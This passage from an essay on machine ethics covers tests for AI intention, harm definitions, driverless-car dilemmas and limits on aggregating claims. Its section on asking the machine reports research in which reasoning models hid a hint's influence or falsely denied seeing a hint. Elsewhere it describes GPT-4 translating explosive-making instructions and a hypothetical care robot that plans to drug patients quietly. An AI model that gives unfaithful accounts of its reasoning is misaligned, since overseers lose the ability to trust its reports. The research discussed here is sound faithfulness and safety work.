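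The method evaluates whole plans. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on a side track, which has a branch with nobody on it. Turning the trolley towards the five looks terrible, unless the agent intends to throw a second switch and send it down the empty branch. In the model, throwing the second switch is part of what the agent intends when throwing the first.

An observer doesn't know the agent's values, so the model starts with probabilities for them and updates these by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does. It then predicts the probability that people will call the act permissible:

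permissible = w × f(1 − probability that the agent intended harm) + (1 − w) × g(lives saved − lives lost)

Here f and g are S-shaped curves that turn their inputs into numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers set w to 0.8. Suppose an act saves five people and kills one. With the published curves, the formula gives 0.80 if an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent intended harm, and 0.24 if the observer thinks the chance is 60 per cent. A purely outcome-based rule could not distinguish these two cases, because the same number of people are saved and killed in both.

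To test it, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of the trolley problem. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or the agent's brother. In every version analysed, a man called Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible and whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, or to save those on the main track. They also judged whether he valued all lives equally. They were most inclined to infer an intention to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when the brother was on the side track.

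The model's predictions correlated with the averaged answers at 0.97, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. The fit is very close, but the averages came from only 11 similar cases. The loop track and the track with two switches weren't among them; for the loop, the researchers compared the model only with the general pattern in published results. The direction of influence is also uncertain. In the model, intention influences permissibility, but the effect Knobe reported runs the other way and would produce a similar correlation.

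### Testing a machine from outside

We can't read the utility function of a large neural network as we can read the painkiller table, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer records the machine's policy in a situation, then guarantees the effect and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have changed it, the machine intended the effect. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy in every variation of its environment and changes policy only for a real gain.

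They apply it to agents that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right. One agent was trained only on these levels, and the other on levels with the coin in various places. In a standard level, both run to the right and get the coin. When the coin is directly in front of them, the first agent still runs to the end of the level, while the second takes the coin and no longer heads for the end. Only the second agent intended to get the coin. These two agents are a real counterpart to the painkiller robots, though no harm is involved. The researchers also didn't check every smaller set of effects, which would have been infeasible.

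Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to get help.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. More likely, the added sentence changed something else. It may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. With a language model, an experimenter can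 guarantee an effect only by adding words, which may also change the model's behavior in other ways.

The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat switches off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway, so it would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and say that their definition is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. The breadth is a minor problem for a safety test, but it matters more to anyone who wants to say that a machine has reasons of its own.

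### Motive

Some of what we call motive is just a further intention. Suppose Robot 1 relieved pain only because comfortable patients gave it high ratings. Pain relief would then be a means, and the same test would show this, because the robot would leave the patient in pain if it were sure of a high rating anyway. We can treat the rescuer who wants a reward in the same way.

This method cannot tell us anything about motive beyond the last goal in the chain. One nurse relieves pain out of kindness and another out of a sense of duty, and neither has any further goal. A planner has goals and subgoals, and it would represent both nurses' final goal as the same number.

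The 2015 model includes a thin version of malice. It allows for agents who put a negative value on other people's lives, and assigns a 10 per cent prior probability that an agent wants to kill as many people as possible. A machine's utility function could easily put a negative value on people's lives too. Whether that would make the machine malicious or only dangerous depends on what else malice requires, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could meet those further requirements.

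Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that machines cannot be moral because ethical dilemmas belong to particular people, an idea he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma and has organs that could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, though he sees nothing shallow in using an app to work out mortgage payments. The difference is that if Adam's decision turns out badly, the remorse will be his, whatever the app advised. A decision can't belong to a machine in this way, because we can't make sense of a machine feeling remorse. Sparrow thinks we could do so only if guilt could blight the machine's life and its face and body were expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from fake.

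This account plausibly explains why Adam can't hand over his decision, but it doesn't rule out testing a machine for intention. Robot 2 will never feel remorse, but its plan still relies on the patient's drowsiness, and an engineer can detect that reliance without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent.

Other philosophers ask less of a moral agent. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) surveys their views. Floridi and Sanders require only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable when viewed at the right level of abstraction. List argues that suitably organised AI systems can meet the conditions we already apply to groups such as companies. Butlin argues that a system can act for reasons without having beliefs or desires. Some reinforcement learning systems learn what tends to follow from each act and look several steps ahead before choosing. For Butlin, such a system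 acts for reasons because the facts about what tends to follow from an act count in favour of it, given the system's goal.

Semler thinks that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that machines could in principle be moral agents, though current ones aren't. Semler argues that even if a chatbot acts for reasons, they aren't moral reasons. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and if the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would give them. The chatbot resembles a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

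The comparison assumes that a system aims at whatever its training rewarded. The first CoinRun agent is a counterexample, since its training rewarded collecting coins but it learned to run to the right. A chatbot trained on ratings might also have learned some other goal, better or worse. To find out, we would have to vary the case and see what the chatbot does, as with Robot 1 and its ratings. Semler's argument still shows that good answers alone are weak evidence of good motives, because a system that aimed only at ratings would give them too.

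### Whose intention counts

If Sparrow is right, people do all the ethics involved in using AI, and either the designers or the users are responsible for what the machine does. It may then seem simpler to test their intentions and ignore the machine's.

Suppose a hospital asks engineers for a robot that reduces night calls, and nobody thinks of drugging patients. During training, the robot learns that drowsy patients don't ring, and it plans to make them drowsy. The hospital and the engineers intend only quieter nights, so a test of human intentions alone would miss that the robot's plan uses harm as a means. The engineers may be at fault for carelessness, but the test needs to detect the plan before anyone assigns fault.

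The opposite mismatch is also possible, where the user's intention is bad but the machine's plan is harmless. A man might ask Robot 1 to give his aunt her painkiller so that she will sleep while he looks for her will. If she is in pain and the dose is due, she should have it whatever he intends. As with Mill's tyrant, his intention is evidence of what he will do next, so the robot can raise its estimate of the probability of a theft and alert a nurse. But a test for harmful means has to examine the machine's plan.

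### Asking the machine

Semler warns that a language model can produce a moral reason that played no part in its choice. Reading a model's explanation may therefore not reveal why it did something, even though this seems easier than other ways of finding out and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a standard psychological test of moral development, it appeared to reason at the highest level, but its training data may have included plenty of examples of such reasoning.

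Researchers test whether explanations are faithful using much the same method as the definitions of intention use: they change one thing and see what happens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and researchers then ask it again with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether it cites the hint as a reason in its written reasoning.

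*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, across 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint. Some explanations are false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models said they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had shaped their answer.

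Researchers dispute how much this discredits written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right, since an explanation can omit one influence and still describe the others accurately, but the paper's experiments use small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests of faithfulness, such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changes. It also reports an earlier finding that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the earlier study used only one type of hint.

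These experiments test whether a model reports an influence on a quiz answer, not whether it reports its aims. A model might be better or worse at reporting that it meant to use someone's drowsiness to keep a ward quiet. If a language model recommended the sedative and cited the patient's pain, a hospital could test that explanation by presenting the case again with a patient who feels no pain, and then with one who would keep ringing however drowsy the sedative made him. The hospital should word each version in several ways because, as the C-4 trial shows, one added sentence can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the model's aims.

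## Causing harm, allowing harm and owing someone special care

A test of agents' aims can't distinguish Smith, who drowned a child, from Jones, who let one drown. It also can't distinguish a drowning child's parent from a stranger standing on the same riverbank. If these cases differ morally, the difference lies in how the agent is related to the harm or to the victim.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether an act makes someone worse off depends on the baseline, the course of events we compare it with. The baseline also determines whether the act counts as causing harm or merely allowing it. People usually pick a baseline without noticing, but a designer has to specify one for a machine.

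One candidate is the machine doing nothing. On this baseline, a machine causes harm only if someone ends up worse off than if it had stayed idle. Another is the normal course of events, meaning what usually happens in such a situation. A third is what the machine, or the people who run it, owed the person. These baselines give different verdicts on a care robot:

| What the robot does | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the normal course | Compared with what it owed |
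|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong drug, which makes him ill | Causes harm | Causes harm | Causes harm |
| Skips a dose that it always gives and has a duty to give | No harm | Causes harm | Causes harm |
| Stops bringing an extra dessert that it used to bring as a treat | No harm | Causes harm | No harm |
| Leaves a patient unwashed, as this ward always has | No harm | No harm | Causes harm |

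If the baseline is the robot doing nothing, skipping a dose doesn't count as causing harm, which seems too lenient. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a machine that is already running. A ventilator that does nothing stops pumping air, while a car that receives no new command may keep moving at 40 miles an hour. If the baseline is the normal course of events, people become entitled to whatever is usually done for them, and neglect no longer counts as harm once it is common.

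Comparing what the robot did with what it had a duty to do gives the most plausible verdicts in the table. But the designer then has to list the robot's duties before the robot can work out whether it is causing harm, so she can't use the harm test to discover those duties.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use this example to show what a rule based on outcomes can miss. If each treatment works equally often in patients who would have recovered anyway and in those who would have died, the results for 100 patients are:

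| Without treatment, the patient would have | With treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Recovered | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Died | Recovers | 30 | 40 |
| Died | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| | **Total who recover** | **80** | **80** |

A machine that maximises expected survival ranks the two treatments equally. But treatment 2 kills ten patients who would have recovered without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody.

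Richens and colleagues measure this difference by comparing an action with a default action, which here is no treatment. Let a be the action, y its outcome and ā the default. Leaving out the patient's circumstances, the harm is:

h(a, y) = Σ over y* of P(ā would have led to y*, given that a led to y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

We take each outcome that the default might have had for this same patient and weight how much better it would have been by its probability. The "max" stops cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling the harm. We count those cases in a separate sum for benefit.

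If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Both raise expected utility by 0.3 over the default. Richens and colleagues prove that this gain always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An ordinary maximiser will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

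To avoid harm, a machine can maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets the size of the penalty for harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

A machine can't calculate this penalty from survival rates alone. In a trial, 50 per cent of untreated patients would survive, compared with 80 per cent of patients given either drug. Those figures fit both a drug that kills none of the patients who would have recovered without it and a drug that kills 20 in every 100 patients treated. The machine needs a causal model of how the drug works, and the accuracy of its harm estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

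Giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower value would not be a fully reliable way to avoid this. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, the world could change so that maximising that objective leads to needless harm. Harm is needless here if another action would have been at least as good for the person in expectation, with less expected harm. The theorem holds even if the machine retrains after the change, but it doesn't cover how often such changes happen.

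Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that is averse to variance never makes the trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. If it is instead averse to causing harm, it never lowers Alice's expected return.

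The penalty can reduce expected harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose with 2 per cent less expected improvement in symptoms reduced expected harm by 90 per cent.

It can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 cures 85 per cent of patients and kills 15 per cent. Its expected harm is 0.075, so with λ at 1 it scores 0.775, and the machine still chooses treatment 1, which scores 0.8. As a result, five more patients in every hundred die. Any patient who cared only about surviving and didn't know which group she was in would choose treatment 2.

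Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 when survival rates are equal, which seems a reasonable way to break a tie. Letting more patients die so that the doctor causes fewer of the deaths is much harder to justify, at least when the patients at risk are the same people who stand to benefit. The penalty for causing harm makes more sense when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit.

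### Falling below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* in place of a default action. An act harms a person if:

1. the outcome leaves the person below the default utility;
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left the person even worse off.

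The default explains why the same omission can be harmful in one place and harmless in another. Suppose a diner decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he does no harm, even though his act and its effect on the waiter are the same.

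The second condition handles cases where someone else would have caused the harm anyway. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died without the bombing too, but the drone still harmed them under this condition, because Beckers and colleagues let us hold some actual facts fixed when we ask what would have happened otherwise. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, and if we hold that fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live.

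The main example is a driverless car that detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. The standard gives its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been if the cars had collided. Suppose escaping injury is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the other car 0.

The manufacturer compares steering into the fence with doing nothing. If we hold fixed that Bob never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt had his own car not steered into the fence, so his car harmed him. But doing nothing would in fact have led to the collision, so the harm isn't strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob adds a third option, alerting him. He believes he could have steered around the obstacle, and if he is right, the harm is strict. The definition shows that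 Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

The two groups criticise each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is whatever the guidelines recommend, the doctor took the default and so did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment, while someone who asks about a doctor's failure to treat wants a comparison with what the guidelines recommend.

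They in turn describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The first sharpshooter didn't fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. This is a good counterexample because holding facts fixed, which gave the right answer for the drone, gives the wrong one here. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the user choose which causal paths to count, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives users too much freedom to get the answer they want.

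Both definitions leave the default to the user. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may be using different defaults. Leaving the default open works for a court, which can hear arguments about it after the event. But a machine's designer has to choose defaults before the machine acts, and so has to take a side in such disagreements.

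### A car that is already moving

Defaults are especially hard to choose for a moving machine. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard asks whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to driverless cars the same way it does to people.

Woollard starts with two human cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can get past in time only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Woollard thinks it is wrong for Bob to push the boulder but permissible for him to drive on. Bob lives and Victor dies if he does either, so this is another matched pair for the argument from identical outcomes.

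Woollard explains this by arguing that our bodies and possessions belong to us only if we have two kinds of protection. Other people may not damage what is ours, and we don't have to make it constantly available to meet their needs. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may take it, or if I must use it to type strangers' documents whenever this would help them more than it would burden me. The ban on doing harm protects Victor from being pushed, and the permission to allow harm means Bob doesn't have to give up his life.

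A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a person or a machine is driving. But the ban on doing harm protects people only from agents, so a lightning strike violates nobody's rights. Woollard discusses the view of Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to human agents, because the machines lack consciousness and therefore have no beliefs or desires.

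Woollard replies that we already count drivers as doing what their cars do. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to steer away, the driver does harm, even though she does not move and does not intend it. We could extend this practice to driverless cars by treating some person as doing what the car does, or by treating the car itself as an agent.

Woollard also gives a case that limits our choice. A driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road when it detects a pedestrian trapped ahead. If it stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation for this is that continuing would do harm.

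If so, "no new command" is the wrong baseline for a moving car. A better baseline might be the car not being on the road at all. The pedestrian would then have lived and the passenger would still have been ill, so continuing kills the pedestrian, while stopping only allows the passenger to die. Even this comparison depends on details, since without the car the passenger might have called an ambulance.

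This also changes the usual dilemma in which a car must hit five people or swerve into one. If staying on course counts as doing harm, the car does harm either way, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives no reason to stay on course.

The permission to *allow* harm carries over less well to machines. In a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard, who assumes that the car is empty, asks whom this would demand too much of. The car has no body of its own to protect, and its programmers must program some response to the situation anyway. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible. But if it is, and if the law protects the people responsible for the car, a society could require cars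 to intervene as a condition of using the road.

Passengers complicate this, because a car that puts itself in the way of a crash puts them there too. Woollard points out that the car would be doing something to its passengers, who would not be sacrificing themselves because they do nothing. A passenger therefore has a protection against being harmed, where a human driver would have permission to refuse a sacrifice. She suggests that we may be negotiating new moral distinctions for these machines as well as applying old ones.

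### Three ways to build in a special duty

A car's passengers might also have a claim to its care that pedestrians lack. Parents, doctors and lawyers have agent-relative duties of this kind. These duties begin and end in different ways. A parent's duty lasts for years and doesn't depend on a contract, a doctor can hand over her patients at the end of a shift, and a client can dismiss his lawyer.

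The simplest way to include a duty of special care in a decision rule is to give extra weight to what happens to the person owed that care. Suppose a care robot gives double weight to everything that happens to Patient A, whom the hospital has assigned to it. It can spend an hour sparing A 6 units of pain or sparing Patient B 10. Helping A scores 12 and helping B scores 10, so the robot helps A. That seems acceptable if B has his own robot.

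Now suppose the robot could take B's pain-relief pump and give it to A, sparing A 6 units of pain and causing B 10. A's weighted gain is 12 and B's loss is 10, so the robot takes the pump. Whatever the weight, the robot treats the two cases alike, because the gains and losses are the same size in both.

A second method attaches specific duties to a role. The robot might have to visit each of its assigned patients every two hours and treat everyone alike between visits. The designer can then specify what A can expect without putting a number on how much more A matters. When the hospital changes the assignments, the duty passes to another robot. But the designer has to foresee what the role requires, and two assigned patients may need a visit at the same time.

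The third method limits what the robot may do to other people for A's sake. The robot may give A more of its time, but it may not take equipment that B needs. This gives the right answer about the pump, but it requires a baseline that already gives B a claim to the pump.

Human professions combine all three methods. A lawyer gives extra weight to her client's interests, has particular duties such as keeping his secrets, and may not bribe a witness on his behalf.

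### Surveys about passengers and pedestrians

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys on what people want from a car that can save pedestrians only by killing its own passengers. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, all US residents.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
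| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers at all costs? | Median 50 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that minimises deaths, if it would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median 19 |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government does not require it to minimise deaths? | Median 59 |
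| How likely are you to buy one if the government does require it? | Median 21 |

Participants thought that cars should minimise deaths and were happy for other people to own such cars, but for themselves they preferred one that would protect its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's cooperation without cooperating themselves. Regulation is the usual solution, but most participants opposed it here. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice of passengers was below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten people.

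Participants' reluctance to make the car swerve, rather than partiality towards passengers, may explain the 23 per cent result. One person dies either way in these scenarios, but the car hits the pedestrian if it continues and kills the passenger if it swerves. Another of the surveys supports this explanation, because participants also gave low marks to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another when no passenger was at risk.

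Other researchers have treated these results cautiously. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which may not reflect real situations. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that attitudes to such a new issue may change. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, though a real car could only estimate each person's probability of death.

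Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car in a study whose title states its overall conclusion, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*. One condition involved sacrificing oneself. Even if people would sacrifice themselves while driving, they might not buy a car that made that decision for them, or put their children in it.

Buyers' reluctance could affect the number of deaths more than how cars resolve the dilemmas. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars would prevent 900 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that requiring them to sacrifice passengers would prevent 5 more. If this requirement put off even 1 per cent of buyers, about nine more people would die each year. Bonnefon and colleagues make the same point without figures, warning that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents because it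 could delay a safer technology.

### The norms of a role

The surveys asked what people prefer, but a machine's duties might depend on something other than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system serving one person should follow the norms appropriate to its role, not simply that person's preferences. They argue that a general-purpose assistant, for example, should follow the ideal of a good assistant.

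They think developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. Their judgments are therefore evidence about a standard for assistants, although developers often describe the training as matching human preferences.

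Under this proposal, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It respects the user's values, which may differ from an immediate request. It also respects other people. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, the assistant might try to dissuade him, and it might refuse a request to harm someone directly.

This gives the machine both a duty attached to its role and a limit on what it may do to outsiders, without requiring a number for how much more the user matters. But the limit covers only direct harm, and an assistant can disadvantage outsiders in many other ways, such as booking every free appointment at a clinic in case its user needs one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a complete list of norms, and they say society will have to decide on them collectively.

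Norms can also change after training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that preference-based training uses data fixed at the time of collection, so the model doesn't update as people and the world change. A machine that learned the norms of its role this way would likewise miss later changes to them. This is a particular concern for driverless cars, because people don't yet have settled expectations of what such a car owes its passengers.

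### The outsider's complaint

Critics may accept that a doctor should put her patients first and still object to a car that puts its buyer first. A pedestrian has no contract with the manufacturer and gets nothing from the sale, yet the buyer has paid for a car that would kill the pedestrian to save him. In a 2019 talk, the philosopher John Harris argued that drivers, human or machine, are not entitled to automatically impose risk or death on innocent road users to avoid even the slightest risk to themselves.

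A defender of special duties could reply that they benefit everyone when everyone has someone to look after them. If every patient has a robot nurse, each gains from his own robot's attention and loses little from the attention other patients get. But this gives little support to a car that protects its passenger, because pedestrians have no car protecting them. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a two-in-three chance of dying if the car protects its passenger, and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. She would reject passenger protection. Only people who ride much more than they walk have a selfish reason to accept it.

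Antti Kauppinen, whom Woollard discusses, goes further and argues that cars should shift risk from innocent outsiders to the cars' users, because the users are responsible for creating it. Woollard agrees that responsibility matters but thinks the situation may be more complicated. For example, a child in the back seat didn't choose the journey, and a pedestrian may have run into the road without looking. Woollard's point that a car driving into a wall does harm to its passengers also counts against a general rule of sacrificing them.

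Passengers and pedestrians both have a claim that a self-driving car not harm them, and buying the car doesn't make the passenger's claim stronger. The fairest design would therefore not give passengers extra weight when the car has to choose whom to harm. It could still favour them in other ways, such as calling for help for them first after a crash, as long as it called for the pedestrians too.

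## Leaving out claims too small to count

When a car has to choose which person to kill, each person stands to lose their life. Other choices set one person's life against small losses to many people, and a rule that adds up all the losses will favour the larger group if it is large enough. To prevent this, *Moral Relevance Approach for AI Ethics* proposes a relevance check, in which the machine must confirm that the decision is "morally relevant to the person involved" before it applies the utilitarian principle.

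The article gives two cases. In *Risky Electricity*, the choice is between saving a driver's life and sparing thousands of people a brief power cut, and the article concludes that the driver should be saved. In *Risky Highway*, an autonomous vehicle can save either its driver or five passers-by.

The article gives no verdict on *Risky Highway*. It describes saving the five as the consequentialist choice and saving the driver as a reasonable choice for other people. The check can't settle that dispute because all six people have a claim to stay alive. Every claim passes, and the utilitarian principle then favors saving the five. A designer who wants the car to put its owner first needs a different test, based on a special duty to the owner.

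*Risky Electricity* is also a weaker case than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a death counts as a loss of 85 and a short power cut as a loss of 0.001 per person. If the cut affects 5,000 people, their losses add up to only 5, so simple addition already favors saving the driver. The check makes a difference only when the cut affects more than 85,000 people, because only then does the sum exceed 85.

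Reviewer 2 also pointed out that a power cut might kill a hundred people in a hospital. The author agreed that the case was "not the most fortunate" but replied that it still shows why a machine should compare how serious the losses are before adding them up. This reply is fair because the article stipulates that the cut is insignificant. With a real car, there is no such guarantee, and thousands of homes could easily include someone who depends on a ventilator. The check therefore has to examine each person's claim rather than a whole event such as "a power cut".

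### Adding up is a separate issue from motives

The article supports its check partly with the argument from identical outcomes, but that argument doesn't apply to *Risky Electricity*, where the driver is dead in one outcome and alive in the other. The pure outcome-based rule doesn't rank the two options equally. If the rule goes wrong, it is because V adds up small inconveniences until they outweigh a life.

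A consequentialist can also refuse to add up small losses. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that the philosopher Larry Temkin limits aggregation when he judges which outcomes are *better*. Temkin thinks it is worse for fifty people to become quadriplegic than for virtually any number to have a short, mild headache. Someone who agrees can still believe that we must always bring about the best outcome. Conversely, someone who thinks that intentions matter or that killing is worse than letting die can accept that enough headaches outweigh a life when we choose whom to help.

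Simpler ways to protect the driver inside V have side effects. Steuwer considers two of these methods in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. A designer could make each death infinitely bad, but then no number of people facing paraplegia could outweigh one death. Or she could cap the total badness of each kind of harm, so that headaches never add up to a death. But if severe disabilities are also capped, then once enough people face one, sparing one more person changes the total very little and could matter less than curing a single headache.

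### Jones and the World Cup

The idea of a relevance check comes mainly from Scanlon. *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart, 2022) quotes his best-known case. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon asks whether it matters if one million or a hundred million people are watching, and it is hard to believe that it does.

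Scanlon suggests that the number of people affected matters only when the smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Otherwise we should prevent the larger harm, however many people would suffer the smaller one.

Frances Kamm defends a similar view, which she calls the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. In one of her cases, a drug can save either A's life or B's, and if we save B we can also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. This goes further than Scanlon's case, because the sore throat would only break a tie between two lives, not outweigh one.

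The 2024 article also draws on Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it is excluded by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Critics object that reasonable rejection is redundant in explaining why an act is wrong. Suppose Jones can reasonably reject a principle that leaves him in agony for the sake of a football match. The critics argue that leaving him there is wrong because he is in agony for something so minor, and that his being able to reject the principle adds nothing to this explanation.

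The article replies that it offers a foundation for connecting people with one another, not a definition of wrongness. That doesn't answer the objection, because the article also claims that acts are wrong because such principles exclude them. But the relevance check doesn't depend on contractualism. On either account, the machine has to detect Jones's agony and the trivial burden of ending it. The article quotes Seth Lazar's view that relevance lets us resist aggregation without accepting a contractualist theory.

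### A procedure that a machine could follow

The article doesn't explain how to measure relevance. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a more exact principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. As a procedure, it has five steps:

1. List everyone whose well-being depends on the choice. Each of them has a claim.
2. Give each claim a strength, which is greater the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
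3. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it, meaning that the machine can't satisfy both.
4. Discard the claim if it is too weak compared with that competitor.
5. Add up the remaining claims that each option would satisfy, and choose the option with the highest total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are "too weak" by asking how far people may put themselves first. As Steuwer explains the test, nobody has to accept paraplegia to save a stranger's life, so a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant to a claim to avoid death. But a person should put up with a headache to save a life. People with headaches therefore can't complain when someone else saves a life instead of curing their headaches, because they would have had to bear the headache to save that life themselves. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, states the test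 as whether we could sympathise with a person's desire to put their own claim first.

Kamm and the philosopher Victor Tadros reject this explanation of relevance. The test is still useful to a designer because it is easier to ask people what a bystander must give up for a stranger than to ask for a ratio between two harms.

A program needs a specific ratio to decide which claims are too small to count. Suppose a death has a strength of 85, a severe impairment 9 and a mild impairment 1, and the machine discards any claim less than one tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Severe impairments are then relevant to death (9/85 is about 0.106) and mild impairments are relevant to severe ones (1/9 is about 0.111), but mild impairments are not relevant to death (1/85 is about 0.012).

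| The machine can prevent | Totals after discarding | It prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One death or ten severe impairments | 85 against 90 | The severe impairments |
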